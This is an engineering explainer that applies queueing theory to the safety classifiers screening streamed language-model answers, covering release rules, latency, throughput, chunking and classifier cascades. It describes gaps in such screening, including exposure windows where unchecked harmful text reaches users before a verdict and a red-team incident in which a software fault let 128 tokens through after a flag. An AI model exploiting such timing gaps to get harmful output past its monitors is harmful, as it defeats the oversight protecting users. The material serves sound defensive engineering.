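# Queueing models of safety classifiers that screen streamed model outputs

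## How streamed answers are screened, and the queueing terms needed

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could follow the user's prompt, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until it picks a marker that ends the answer. Companies that offer such models usually also run safety classifiers, which estimate whether text is harmful, for example whether it explains how to make a weapon. Some classifiers examine the user's prompt, and others examine the model's output. The output classifiers together form the system's screening layer.

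Two figures describe how fast an answer appears. Time to first token is the time between the user submitting the query and the model generating the first token. Time per token, or inter-token latency, is the average gap between one token and the next. Streaming sends each token to the user as soon as the model generates it. This leaves the time per token largely unchanged, as NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* explains, but it lets the user start reading before the answer is finished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes half a second to produce the first token and 20 milliseconds for each one after that. A 500-token answer then takes about 10.5 seconds, and without streaming the user sees nothing until it is finished. With streaming, the user starts reading after half a second and never catches up with the model, because 50 tokens a second is far faster than anyone reads.

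Screening can reduce this gain. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) write in *Predict, Don't React* that an operator using a classifier built for finished text must either hold the answer back until the check is over or show it early and accept an "exposure window" in which the user may already be reading harmful text.

### Kinds of classifier

The kind that needs the least computation is a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model produces at each layer as it processes text. The generator computes them anyway, so a probe adds little work and needs no queue of its own. But Kavumba and colleagues note that the operator must have access to the model's internals, and that the probe depends on one architecture and saved version of the model.

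A token-level classifier is a separate model that classifies streamed text after every token. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team (2025) built such classifiers by adding small classification heads to the last layer of language models with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The classifiers do not reprocess earlier tokens, so their total running time grows nearly in proportion to the length of the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a similar design, with a fine-tuned language model that estimates at each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the stream once the score passes a threshold.

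The third option is a separate language model that acts as a judge, prompted to read a passage and write a verdict. *FreoStream* (2026) notes in its survey of guardrails that such judges normally need the full answer. An operator can still apply one to a stream by resubmitting the text each time it grows, as the Qwen Team did in a simulation with pieces of 32 tokens. The judge then rereads all the earlier text each time, so at the twentieth piece it reads 640 tokens to check 32 new ones.

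A judge is somewhat more accurate than a token-level classifier on finished text. The Qwen Team put the gap between its own two models at about two points of F1, a score that combines missed harms with false alarms. To compare the two on unfinished text, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, ran the 8-billion-parameter versions on growing answers from five test sets and counted how often each flagged a safe answer at any point. The judge did so more often on all five, with rates between 5% and 20% on four of them and 45% on the fifth, where the token-level classifier's rate was 13%. Yu and colleagues built the fifth test set themselves, and it includes the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. But the judge caught more of the harmful answers within their first sentence. Their own system, SentGuard, is a 4-billion-parameter model trained on unfinished answers, and an operator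 calls it once per sentence.

Many systems run more than one classifier. A stage is one classifier together with its queue and the servers that run it. A chunk is the text submitted for one check, and a classifier call is one request to one classifier to judge one chunk. A chunk can be anything from a single token to a whole answer. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, a reference page for agents on Amazon Bedrock, gives a default interval of 50 characters and notes that a larger interval means fewer calls. NVIDIA suggests 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context and 128 where latency matters more. Its software also keeps 50 earlier tokens by default so that a check can catch a violation that straddles two chunks. At roughly four characters per token, the AWS default requires about sixteen times as many classifier calls as 200-token chunks for the same answer.

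### Four release rules

A release rule settles when text may reach the user. There are four basic ones:

1. Hold the whole answer. The user sees nothing until the model has finished and every classifier has passed the text.
2. Pause at each chunk. The generator stops after each chunk and resumes only when the verdict is in. The user sees each chunk once it has passed.
3. Hold while generating. The generator carries on with the next chunk while the classifiers check the last one, and a buffer keeps each chunk from the user until it has passed.
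4. Release first. Text goes to the user at once and the classifiers check it in the background. If one of them flags it, the system stops the stream and the application withdraws what the user has already seen.

Holding the whole answer is the default in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and in OpenAI's guardrails library, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends it where compliance is critical. It is the safest of the four methods, but it removes the entire benefit of streaming. It also wastes computation, because the model finishes answers that an earlier check would have stopped. Pausing at each chunk avoids that waste, but each check then adds its full duration to the time the answer takes.

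Yu and colleagues describe holding while generating in the most detail. In their design, the user reads one sentence while SentGuard checks the next and the model writes the one after that. They expect no stalls after the first verified sentence, but this requires each verdict to arrive before the model finishes the next sentence. When a classifier falls behind, either the buffer grows or the generator has to wait (backpressure).

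Commercial services offer this kind of buffered streaming. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the Azure OpenAI service by default buffers output, runs its filters on it, and then returns either the chunk or an error. Amazon's Bedrock does much the same in what AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls synchronous mode, and AWS acknowledges that this adds some latency. Neither company specifies whether the model keeps generating during a check, so these defaults could be pausing at each chunk or holding while generating. Either way, the words no longer reach the user in a smooth flow. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for developers, describes the resulting Azure streaming as "slow and in big chunks", and some users report fixing this by switching to release first.

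Microsoft calls the release-first approach an asynchronous filter. It advertises the filter as adding no latency and guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is perhaps 170 words, so a user could see a whole paragraph that should have been blocked. In one of Microsoft's sample streams, the request is for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The opening words go out unchecked, and then a filter for copyrighted material stops the stream after examining characters 65 to 1,056.

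Providers mostly leave it to the application to withdraw text already sent. Microsoft advises developers to redact it. NVIDIA warns that in its equivalent mode objectionable text may already have been sent, and makes the calling program responsible for handling it. AWS describes blocking the chunks that follow a violation but gives no way to recall earlier ones. Its asynchronous mode also cannot mask sensitive information such as personal data.

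It is less clear whether Anthropic's interface checks text before sending it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns developers that a safety classifier may end an answer midway, and tells them to discard whatever has arrived by then. In the example in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a greeting arrives before the refusal. The greeting may still have been checked, because a token-level classifier can pass the first fifty tokens and then flag the fifty-first, which changes how the first fifty look. Any rule that shows text before the answer is complete therefore needs a way to retract it.

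Even a short delay in stopping a flagged answer can let harmful content through, as Sharma and colleagues found by accident when they paid outsiders to attack a guarded model. One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, meaning a prompting method that defeats the safeguards on nearly every question in a domain. The cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

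Better classifiers shorten the window. Kavumba and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether a text's likely continuations are harmful, and tested it on 813 unsafe answers. In 92.6% of cases, the 8-billion-parameter version flagged the answer by the end of the sentence that annotators had marked as unsafe. It flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. But this test measures only the position in the text at which the classifier flags an answer, and treats every verdict as instantaneous. In a live system, a classifier call may have to wait its turn, and under release first the user keeps receiving text in the meantime.

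### Queueing terms

Predicting such waits is the business of queueing theory, which goes back to a 1909 paper on telephone traffic by Agner Krarup Erlang, an engineer at the Copenhagen telephone exchange. No published study appears to have applied its network models to a chain of safety classifiers, but the basic picture carries over easily. Calls arrive at a stage, wait if every server is busy, receive service and leave. A server here is anything that handles one call at a time, such as one copy of a classifier on one processor. (Processors that work on many calls in a batch fit the picture less well.)

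The table defines the standard quantities. The figures on the right are invented, and describe a stage with a single server.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate, λ | Classifier calls reaching the stage per second | 40 per second |
| Service time | How long a call takes once work on it begins | 20 ms on average |
| Waiting time | How long a call queues before work on it begins | 80 ms on average |
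| Sojourn time | Waiting time plus service time | 100 ms on average |
| Offered load | Arrival rate times mean service time, in erlangs: the average number of servers kept busy | 0.8 erlangs |
| Utilisation, ρ | Offered load divided by the number of servers | 0.8 |

A second server would leave the offered load at 0.8 erlangs but cut utilisation to 0.4. A queue is stable only while utilisation is below 1. If 60 calls a second arrived at the single server, which can complete 50, the queue would grow by ten calls every second for as long as that arrival rate lasted.

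Calls wait 80 milliseconds for a server that is idle a fifth of the time because they arrive irregularly. The usual model of irregular arrivals is the Poisson process, in which calls arrive at a constant average rate and the number arriving in one stretch of time is independent of the number in any other. The gaps between calls then follow an exponential distribution, with many short gaps and a few long ones. At 40 calls a second, the average gap is 25 milliseconds, which is longer than the 20-millisecond service time, but about 55% of the gaps are shorter than 20 milliseconds. Calls therefore bunch up, and the server can't use the idle time between bunches to serve calls that arrive later.

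Queueing theorists label their models with Kendall's notation. The first letter describes the arrivals, the second describes the service times, and the number at the end counts the servers. M stands for memoryless, which means that the time remaining in a gap between arrivals or in a service has the same distribution however long it has already lasted. M/M/1 is therefore a queue with Poisson arrivals, exponential service times and one server. The 80 milliseconds in the table comes from this model. M/M/c has c servers. A D in either letter position means constant times, and a G allows any distribution.

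One result needs none of these assumptions. Little's law connects the average number of calls present in a stage, L, with the arrival rate and the average sojourn time, W:

L = λ × W

To see why, imagine that every call pays one cent for each second it spends in the stage. With L calls present on average, the stage collects L cents a second. But λ calls arrive each second and each pays W cents in total, so the income is also λ × W cents a second. In the example, 40 calls a second times 0.1 seconds gives 4 calls present on average. The same argument applied to the server alone gives 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 calls, which is the offered load, and the other 3.2 calls are in the queue. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals and any order of service, provided the queue is stable and the averages cover a long enough period. It is useful because counting calls is often easier than timing them. If a monitoring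 screen showed an average of 12 calls in this stage at the same arrival rate, the mean sojourn time would be 300 milliseconds.

### Added delay and lost throughput

People who complain that screening slows a system down may mean that each answer takes longer to reach its reader, or that the system can serve fewer answers. A stage can have either problem without the other.

A judge that needs 400 milliseconds per call and runs on 100 servers can handle 250 calls a second (the numbers are again invented). If only 50 calls arrive each second, hardly any of them wait, but each still takes 400 milliseconds, and adding another hundred servers would not shorten that time. A token-level classifier that needs 5 milliseconds per call and runs on one server adds a delay no reader would notice, but it can complete at most 200 calls a second. If the operator cuts each answer into 20 chunks, the whole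 system can serve at most ten answers a second with one classifier server, or twenty with two, however fast the generator is.

Published figures usually cover either delay or computation, but not both. Microsoft's promise of no added latency covers only delay. The asynchronous filter still has to read the output, and if it lacked capacity, the text would arrive on time but the verdicts would be late. The 23.7% inference overhead that Sharma and colleagues reported for their classifiers in early 2025 measures added computation, which affects how many machines the operator needs. It does not measure how long a reader waits.

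The two problems are easy to confuse in daily operation because waiting time climbs steeply as utilisation nears 1, so the first sign that a stage is running out of capacity is slow answers. An operator can tell them apart by splitting the sojourn time into waiting time and service time. More servers or fewer calls would reduce long waits, while long service times require a faster classifier or a different release rule.

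## Working out the load and finding the slowest stage

Operators usually plan in answers per second, but each stage's servers process classifier calls. A stage's arrival rate is the number of answers per second times the number of calls per answer. Multiplying that rate by the mean service time per call gives the stage's offered load.

### From answers to server time

The running example uses figures from Yu and colleagues. The average answer in their test sets had 160 tokens, which they split into 16 chunks of about 10 tokens each. SentGuard took 36 milliseconds on average to judge a chunk together with the text before it. They used these figures to estimate the delay for a single reader. As an illustration, this section applies them to a whole service with many answers in progress at once, which they did not measure. It also assumes that the generator writes each answer at 80 tokens a second,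 one of the speeds they considered.

Each answer then needs this much classifier time:

16 calls × 0.036 seconds = 0.576 seconds

One server can therefore screen 1 ÷ 0.576 = 1.74 answers a second. If the service has to deliver 10 answers a second, the stage receives 160 calls a second, and its offered load is 160 × 0.036 = 5.76 erlangs.

The same comparison works for each chunk. The generator takes 125 milliseconds to write 10 tokens, and the classifier takes 36 milliseconds to check them. Every answer in progress therefore keeps 36 ÷ 125 = 0.288 classifier servers busy, whether it runs to 160 tokens or 1,600. Longer answers add work for the generator and the classifier in the same proportion, provided the service time stays the same as the text grows, which may not be true of a classifier that re-reads everything at each call.

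### The bottleneck law

Each stage has a highest rate of answers that it can keep up with. Every answer passes through every stage, so the lowest of these rates limits the whole system:

answers per second ≤ the smallest, over all stages, of servers ÷ (calls per answer × mean service time)

The stage with the smallest value is the bottleneck. *Bounds on Performance*, a chapter of a 1984 textbook by Edward Lazowska and colleagues, derives the single-server version from utilisation. Raising the arrival rate raises the utilisation of every stage in proportion, and the first stage to reach 1 can take no more, even if every other stage has capacity to spare. The derivation assumes only that the work an answer needs at a stage does not depend on how many other answers are in the system. (Processors that handle calls in batches break this assumption.)

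The generator is also a stage. Suppose it has 20 slots, so it can write 20 answers at once. Each answer occupies a slot for 160 ÷ 80 = 2 seconds, so the generator can complete 20 ÷ 2 = 10 answers a second. Five classifier servers can screen only 5 ÷ 0.576 = 8.7 answers a second, so the classifier is the bottleneck and about 13% of the generator's capacity goes unused. Adding a sixth server raises the classifier's limit to 10.4 answers a second, which makes the generator the bottleneck.

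Six servers is the minimum. At 10 answers a second, they would run at a utilisation of 0.96, and calls would wait a long time. The law doesn't give the length of the wait, because it uses only averages. *Bounds on Performance* shows that averages alone put no upper limit on response times, however low the arrival rate, because calls could arrive in ever larger bunches without changing the average.

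Speeding up any stage other than the slowest doesn't increase the throughput of a saturated system. With five classifier servers, the system would still deliver 8.7 answers a second if the generator were twice as fast. Speeding up the slowest stage helps only until another stage saturates. If SentGuard took 18 milliseconds per call, five servers could screen 17.4 answers a second, but the system's throughput would rise only 15%, from 8.7 to the generator's limit of 10.

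A change can make each answer faster but reduce the system's capacity. The textbook describes an insurance company that wanted to replace the IBM 3790 computers at its twenty sites and expected one candidate, the 8130, to perform 1.5 to 2 times as well. The 8130 had a much faster disk, which cut the average request's disk time from 4.0 seconds to 1.9, but its slightly slower processor raised processor time from 4.6 seconds to 5.1. The total fell from 8.6 seconds to 7.0, so a lone user would have noticed an improvement. But the processor was the bottleneck, and its limit fell from 13.0 requests a minute to 11.8. Benchmarks confirmed that the 8130 did worse once about fifteen terminals were in use, and the company bought a different model.

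Two classifiers that share servers count as one stage, and their service times add up. Suppose the operator of the running example adds a detector for personal data that takes 5 milliseconds per chunk. If the detector had its own server, it could handle 12.5 answers a second and would not affect the system's limit. If it shared the six servers that already run SentGuard, each chunk would need 41 milliseconds in total, and the limit would drop to 9.1 answers a second. Running the two checks in parallel shortens the delay for the reader but does not reduce the total work the servers must do.

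The release rule also affects the maximum throughput. If the generator pauses at each chunk and its slot stays reserved during the check, an answer occupies the slot for at least 2.576 seconds instead of 2. Twenty slots can then deliver at most 7.8 answers a second, no matter how many classifier servers the operator adds.

Counting servers takes care because one processor can often work on several calls at once. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that Uber runs on the requests and answers of its customer-facing agents. On a single accelerator chip, the median call took 19 milliseconds at 5 calls a second and 25 milliseconds at 50. Fifty calls a second at 25 milliseconds each make an offered load of 1.25 erlangs, which is more than one server can handle, yet the chip's utilisation stayed below 65%. The true load was probably higher, because the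 formula needs the mean rather than the median, and the slowest 1% of calls took over 100 milliseconds.

A server in the formulas is therefore a slot for one call, and a chip may hold several slots. The simplest way to avoid guessing the number of slots is to measure the highest call rate that one chip can sustain. Dividing that rate by the number of calls per answer gives the rate at which the chip can screen answers. If a chip could sustain 50 SentGuard calls a second, it could screen 3.1 answers a second, and the running example would need four chips.

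### Chunk size and repeated reading

Chunk size is the easiest part of the load to change. The table shows how changing it affects the running example at 10 answers a second, assuming every call takes 36 milliseconds regardless of how much text it covers.

| Tokens per chunk | Calls per answer | Classifier time per answer | Minimum servers | Tokens read per answer without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
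| 1 | 160 | 5.76 s | 58 | 12,880 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.576 s | 6 | 1,360 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.288 s | 3 | 720 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.144 s | 2 | 400 |
| 160 | 1 | 0.036 s | 1 | 160 |

The top row would suit only a token-level classifier, which does far less work per call. For a judge, larger chunks reduce the number of servers needed, but they delay text that must pass a check before a reader sees it. At 80 tokens a second, a 40-token chunk takes half a second to generate. If text is released first, larger chunks put more unchecked text on the screen before a verdict arrives.

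The last column counts repeated reading. SentGuard judges the whole prefix, meaning all the text so far, at every call. Without caching it reads 10 tokens, then 20, then 30, and so on up to 160, which adds up to 1,360 tokens for a 160-token answer. In general, an answer of n chunks with c tokens each requires this much reading:

c × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2 tokens

The total grows with the square of the answer's length. For a 1,600-token answer in 10-token chunks, the classifier would need to read 128,800 tokens, about 95 times as many as for the 160-token answer.

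In *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, Frost (2026) timed this effect in a much simpler filter, which searches for forbidden patterns without a language model. Frost's company develops the filter, and the timings come from one machine. For a text of 16,384 characters, rescanning the whole prefix after every 8 characters took 770 milliseconds in total, while rescanning after every 512 characters took 12 milliseconds. The formula predicts that the smaller chunks require 62 times as much scanning, and the run took about 62 times as long.

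Frost also tested a version that keeps its place in the text between chunks. It took between 29 and 38 milliseconds at every chunk size. With 8-character chunks, it was 20 times faster than rescanning the text, but with 512-character chunks it was more than twice as slow, because keeping its place adds work for each character. Rescanning can therefore be faster when there are few enough chunks.

How much it matters for a language model depends on how the service time divides into a fixed part and a part that grows with the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a SentGuard call takes 27.5 milliseconds plus 0.1 milliseconds for each token read. In a 160-token answer, the average call reads 85 tokens and takes 36 milliseconds, as before. In a 1,600-token answer, it reads 805 tokens and takes 108 milliseconds. Each longer answer in progress keeps 0.864 servers busy instead of 0.288, so the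 same 20 generator slots need 18 classifier servers instead of 6. A classifier stage sized for short answers would saturate when users began asking for long ones.

Prefix caching removes most of this work. The serving software stores the model's internal state for text it has already processed. As *Harnessing Streaming Video in the Wild* (2026) explains, the software reuses this state whenever a later request begins with the same text. *Attention Once Is All You Need* (2026) describes a version that restores the stored state in the same short time regardless of the text's length. With such a cache, the classifier in the running example processes each of the 160 tokens once.

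Caching can save even more on the classifier's instructions, which are the same at every call. Pal and colleagues report that in Uber's system, a fixed preamble of instructions and policy makes up about 93% of the tokens sent to the classifier. If SentGuard had a 1,000-token preamble (another invented figure), 16 calls without caching would read 16,000 tokens of instructions to check a 160-token answer. Published costs may already include the savings from caching. Sharma and colleagues estimated their 23.7% overhead from per-token costs with prompt caching, so an operator without it should expect to pay more.

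Caching saves time only if a call reaches a server that holds the stored text, and the router in Uber's system accounts for this when it assigns calls. If all the calls for an answer have to go to the same server, six servers behave more like six separate queues than like one queue that any free server can draw from. Calls may then wait at one server while another is idle.

Alternatively, the classifier can read each new chunk with only a fixed number of earlier tokens. The default settings in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* are 200-token chunks and 50 earlier tokens. With these, the classifier reads 1,200 tokens over five calls to screen a 1,000-token answer, compared with 3,000 if it read the whole prefix each time. With the low-latency settings of 50-token chunks and 20 earlier tokens, it reads 1,380 tokens over 20 calls, compared with 10,500. The amount it reads grows in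 proportion to the answer's length, but it can no longer recognise harm that depends on text several paragraphs earlier.

### Cascades and escalation

A cascade reduces the load by sending most text only to a small classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up to its first classifiers, describes one. The team began with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the user's prompt. It checked outputs with a larger model than the previous system used, and needed 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of an updated version. The smaller one checks everything and escalates whatever looks suspicious. The operator can set it to flag generously, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

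| System | Relative compute | Traffic escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Previous system: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | none |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | none |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8 | about 10% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | about 5.5% |

The compute figures are percentages of the previous screening layer's compute, not the generator's. The last row comes from a month of production traffic around December 2025, which the system screened in shadow mode.

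The average cost of a cascade is the first stage's cost plus the escalated share of the second stage's cost. In the first cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one. Taking the larger one's cost as 1, the average is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

and the first stage accounts for 0.333 ÷ 0.433 = 77% of it, exactly the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The cheap classifier dominates the bill because it reads everything. Halving the escalation rate to 5% would save only 12% of the total.

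Routing explains only part of the fall from 150 to 27.8. If the average compute is 0.433 of what the larger classifier would use on all traffic, that classifier alone would be at about 64 on the table's scale. The probe cascade's figures give the same result, since 3.5 ÷ 0.055 is also about 64. Cunningham and colleagues, however, report that the updated classifier alone uses a third of the old one's compute, which would put it at 50. The figures are too rounded to tell which estimate is closer. Either way, newer models and more efficient software cut compute by a factor of 2.3 to 3 before any routing, and the cascade cut it by a further factor of about 2.

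In the running example, the first stage of a cascade with the same proportions would take 12 milliseconds per call and pass a tenth of its calls to SentGuard. The first stage would then need 16 × 0.012 = 0.192 seconds per answer, and SentGuard would need 1.6 × 0.036 = 0.058 seconds. At 10 answers a second, the offered loads would be 1.92 and 0.58 erlangs, so the first stage would need at least two servers and SentGuard at least one. Without the first stage, SentGuard would need at least six.

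The drawback is that SentGuard's single server saturates when the escalation rate reaches 17%, even if users ask for no more answers than before. A rise from 10% to 17% could come from a change in the threshold, a popular news topic that resembles a dangerous one, or a few people who deliberately send suspicious prompts. Escalations may also arrive in clusters. An operator therefore has to monitor the escalation rate as closely as the number of answers.

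When a probe screens first, nearly all the screening computation happens in the second stage, so halving the escalation rate roughly halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Because a probe runs inside the generator, any time it adds slightly lowers the generator's rate in the bottleneck law. *ROM* (2026) reports measurements of a somewhat heavier detector, which looks for needlessly long reasoning rather than harm. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the detector took 0.30% to 0.42% of each generation step. In the running example, that would lower the generator's limit from 10 answers a second to about 9.96.

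A published escalation rate can't be used directly in the formula, because the load also depends on how much text each escalation sends on. Suppose the probe escalates 5.5% of answers in the running example. If SentGuard checks each escalated answer once, it receives an average of 0.055 calls per answer. If it checks all 16 chunks of each escalated answer, it receives 0.88. If 5.5% is instead the chance that each chunk is escalated, independently of the others, the average is again 0.88 calls, but about 60% of all answers go through the slower second check at least once.

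## How much delay screening adds to a single stream

Screening takes time even when no other user's text is waiting. When the system is screening only one stream, the sojourn time of each classifier call equals its service time. The release rule determines how much of that time the reader notices.

### The delay under each release rule

Suppose the generator writes an answer in n equal chunks, each taking g seconds, and every classifier call takes d seconds. The clock starts when the generator begins to write, so prompt processing time is excluded.

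Holding the whole answer adds one check at the end. Pausing at each chunk adds n checks. Holding while generating takes more working out, because each check overlaps with the writing of the next chunk. If the classifier checks an answer's chunks in order, one at a time, then for each chunk:

release time = max(time the generator finishes the chunk, release time of the previous chunk) + sojourn time

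The maximum is there because a check can't start until the chunk is complete and the classifier has finished with the one before.

In the running example, the generator writes a 10-token chunk every 125 milliseconds, and SentGuard checks each chunk in 36 milliseconds. The first chunk is complete at 125 milliseconds and appears at 161. The second is complete at 250 milliseconds, when the classifier is already free, so it appears at 286. Every chunk appears 36 milliseconds after the generator finishes it, however long the answer is.

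A generator that writes 320 tokens a second finishes a chunk every 31.25 milliseconds. The first chunk appears at 67.25 milliseconds. The second is complete at 62.5 milliseconds, but the classifier is still screening the first, so the second appears at 103.25 milliseconds, 40.75 milliseconds after it was complete. The delay grows by another 4.75 milliseconds with each later chunk.

The delay therefore stays at d as long as a check takes no longer than writing the next chunk. When checks take longer than that, the last chunk is late by d + (n − 1) × (d − g), and the reader receives text at the classifier's speed rather than the generator's. For SentGuard with 10-token chunks, this happens when the generator writes more than about 278 tokens a second.

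The table gives the results for all four release rules, assuming that a check of the whole answer also takes d seconds. The last column gives the times of the first and last text in the running example.

| Release rule | First text appears after | Last text appears after | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | one token | n × g | 0.01 s, 2.00 s |
| Hold the whole answer | n × g + d | n × g + d | 2.04 s, 2.04 s |
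| Pause at each chunk | g + d | n × (g + d) | 0.16 s, 2.58 s |
| Hold while generating, d at most g | g + d | n × g + d | 0.16 s, 2.04 s |
| Hold while generating, d above g | g + d | g + n × d | not applicable |
| Release first | one token | n × g | 0.01 s, 2.00 s |

Holding while generating finishes at the same time as holding the whole answer, but the reader can start almost two seconds earlier.

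Release first adds no delay, but the recursion still gives the time at which each verdict arrives. In the running example, the generator writes about three more tokens during a check. If a chunk is harmful from its first word, the reader sees about 13 tokens before the stream stops.

Several servers could also check successive chunks of the same answer in parallel. Each chunk would then have to wait only for its own verdict and those of earlier chunks:

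release time = max(time the generator finishes the chunk + sojourn time, release time of the previous chunk)

At 320 tokens a second, this would keep every chunk's delay at 36 milliseconds. But the stream would keep 36 ÷ 31.25 = 1.15 servers busy on average, so it would need at least two.

### SentGuard's latency estimates

Yu and colleagues compared three of these release rules at five generator speeds. They describe the experiment as a replay of answers from their test sets, but the totals come from formulas that use only the averages in the running example (16 chunks and 36 milliseconds per check). For holding while generating, their formula is:

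added delay = (n − 1) × max(0, d − g) + d

The first term covers the 15 checks that overlap with writing. The last check runs after writing ends, so it always adds its full duration.

The table shows their results in milliseconds. We added the last column, which is the time needed to write the first chunk plus the time for one check.

| Tokens per second | Time to write a chunk | Added by pausing | Added by holding while generating | First words appear after |
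|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 576 | 36 | 536 |
| 40 | 250 | 576 | 36 | 286 |
| 80 | 125 | 576 | 36 | 161 |
| 160 | 62.5 | 576 | 36 | 98.5 |
| 320 | 31.25 | 576 | 102.5 | 67.25 |

Holding the whole answer adds 36 milliseconds at every speed. The figure of 102.5 doesn't match the formula, which gives 15 × 4.75 + 36 = 107.25 for 15 overruns and 102.5 for 14. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

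The faster the generator, the larger the relative delay from pausing. At 20 tokens a second, the answer takes 8 seconds to generate, and pausing adds 576 milliseconds, or 7%. At 320 tokens a second, the answer takes half a second, so the same delay more than doubles the total time.

These results measure added delay at the end of the answer, so they leave out the time a reader waits for the first chunk to fill. At 20 tokens a second without screening, the first token would appear after 50 milliseconds. With screening, the first words appear after 536 milliseconds, almost half a second later, although the table shows an added delay of only 36 milliseconds. A slow generator makes it easy for the classifier to keep up, but takes longer to fill a chunk. An operator could shorten this wait by making the first chunk smaller, but the classifier would then have less text to classify.

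The relevant figure depends on whether a person or a program is receiving the stream. A person who has started reading usually won't notice a small delay later in the stream. A program that needs the complete answer before it can continue is affected only by the delay at the end.

SentGuard's output format makes the 36 milliseconds harder to use for capacity planning. The model writes its verdict and then a short explanation, within a combined limit of 64 tokens, so that the system can act on the verdict before the explanation is finished. For a single stream, only the time to the verdict matters. But the server stays busy until the model stops writing, so if the 36 milliseconds covers only the verdict, using it as the service time would underestimate the offered load. An operator could avoid this by stopping the model once it has given its verdict.

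### Checking every token

A classifier that gives a verdict on every token keeps up with the generator if it takes no longer per token than the generator does. Kavumba and colleagues measured both times on Nvidia H100 chips, using their own StreamGuard classifiers and two generators from Meta's Llama 3 family. They started from a text of 1,024 tokens, timed the next 1,024 steps, and averaged over 100 runs. The generator with 8 billion parameters took 9.8 milliseconds per token. The one with 70 billion parameters, which ran on two chips, took 99.2 milliseconds.

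They divide the classifier's time per decision by the generator's time per token and call the result the decision ratio.

| StreamGuard classifier | Time per decision | Ratio with 8B generator | Ratio with 70B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 0.3B | 2.4 ms | 0.243 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 3.2 ms | 0.330 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 3.7 ms | 0.375 | 0.037 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 4.3 ms | 0.439 | 0.043 |
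| Qwen 3, 1.7B | 4.9 ms | 0.501 | 0.050 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 6.0 ms | 0.616 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 9.5 ms | 0.969 | 0.096 |

Every ratio is below 1, so on average each classifier keeps up with both generators. Parameter count is only a rough guide to speed, because the Qwen classifier with 0.6 billion parameters is slower than both classifiers with 1 billion.

Kavumba and colleagues write the decision ratio as ρ, which is also the usual symbol for utilisation. The ratio equals the server's utilisation only when a single stream has a classifier server to itself. If four streams from the 8B generator shared one server running the smallest classifier, each stream's ratio would still be 0.243, but the server's utilisation would be 0.97.

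Under release first, the ratio also determines how much text appears before a late verdict. Kavumba and colleagues estimate the number of further tokens that reach the user as:

extra tokens = max(0, decision ratio rounded up − 1)

If the ratio is below 1, the verdict on a token arrives before the next token, so no extra tokens appear. If the ratio is between 1 and 2, one extra token appears. In both cases, the token that triggered the verdict has already appeared.

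The formula underestimates the number of extra tokens for ratios above 1 if the classifier has to judge every token in turn. Suppose the 8B generator ran with a classifier that needed 14.7 milliseconds per decision, a ratio of 1.5. The formula predicts one extra token, but the classifier would fall another 4.9 milliseconds behind with each token. Its verdict on the hundredth token would arrive about half a second late, after around 50 more tokens had appeared. For ratios above 1, the formula holds only if the classifier can catch up, for instance by judging all the waiting tokens in one pass.

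Two further delays matter even when the ratio is below 1. One is the round trip, which is the time a token takes to reach the classifier plus the time the verdict takes to return. With the 8B classifier and the 8B generator, a round trip of more than about 0.3 milliseconds would make the verdict arrive after the next token. The classifier would still keep up, but one more token would reach the user.

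A rule meant to prevent false alarms adds another delay that the formula doesn't count. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the streaming classifier flags an answer only when it judges two tokens in a row to be unsafe or controversial. Kavumba and colleagues use a similar rule in their accuracy tests. Waiting for the second verdict lets at least one more token through.

All the StreamGuard times come from a plain installation of the Hugging Face Transformers library. Kavumba and colleagues expect specialised serving software to be faster, but it wouldn't necessarily lower the ratio, because the generator would speed up too. If the generator sped up more than the classifier, the ratio for the tightest pairing could easily rise above 1.

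### Probes inside the generator

A probe avoids the trip to another server, but it can still slow the stream. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay from a probe with about 16 million parameters attached to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The system withholds each token until the probe has passed it, and the model and the probe take turns on the same chip. This is the same as pausing at each chunk, with chunks of one token.

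The test used 20 harmless prompts on Nvidia A800 chips, run one at a time, with and without the probe. The probe was not allowed to end any answer early, so both versions produced exactly the same text. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, the probe raised the total time from 19.32 seconds to 21.71, an increase of 12.4%, or 2.33 milliseconds per answer token. The delay per token barely changed for prompts between 128 and 2,048 tokens long.

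The first token was delayed much more, from 103.5 milliseconds to 127.2. This is probably because the probe reads a token's activations, which don't exist until the model has processed that token. After picking the first token, the model has to run one more step before the probe can check it. A normal step takes about 19 milliseconds and a check about 2, which accounts for most of the extra 24. Each later step produces a new token while processing the previous one for the probe, so the reader stays one token behind the model but doesn't fall further back.

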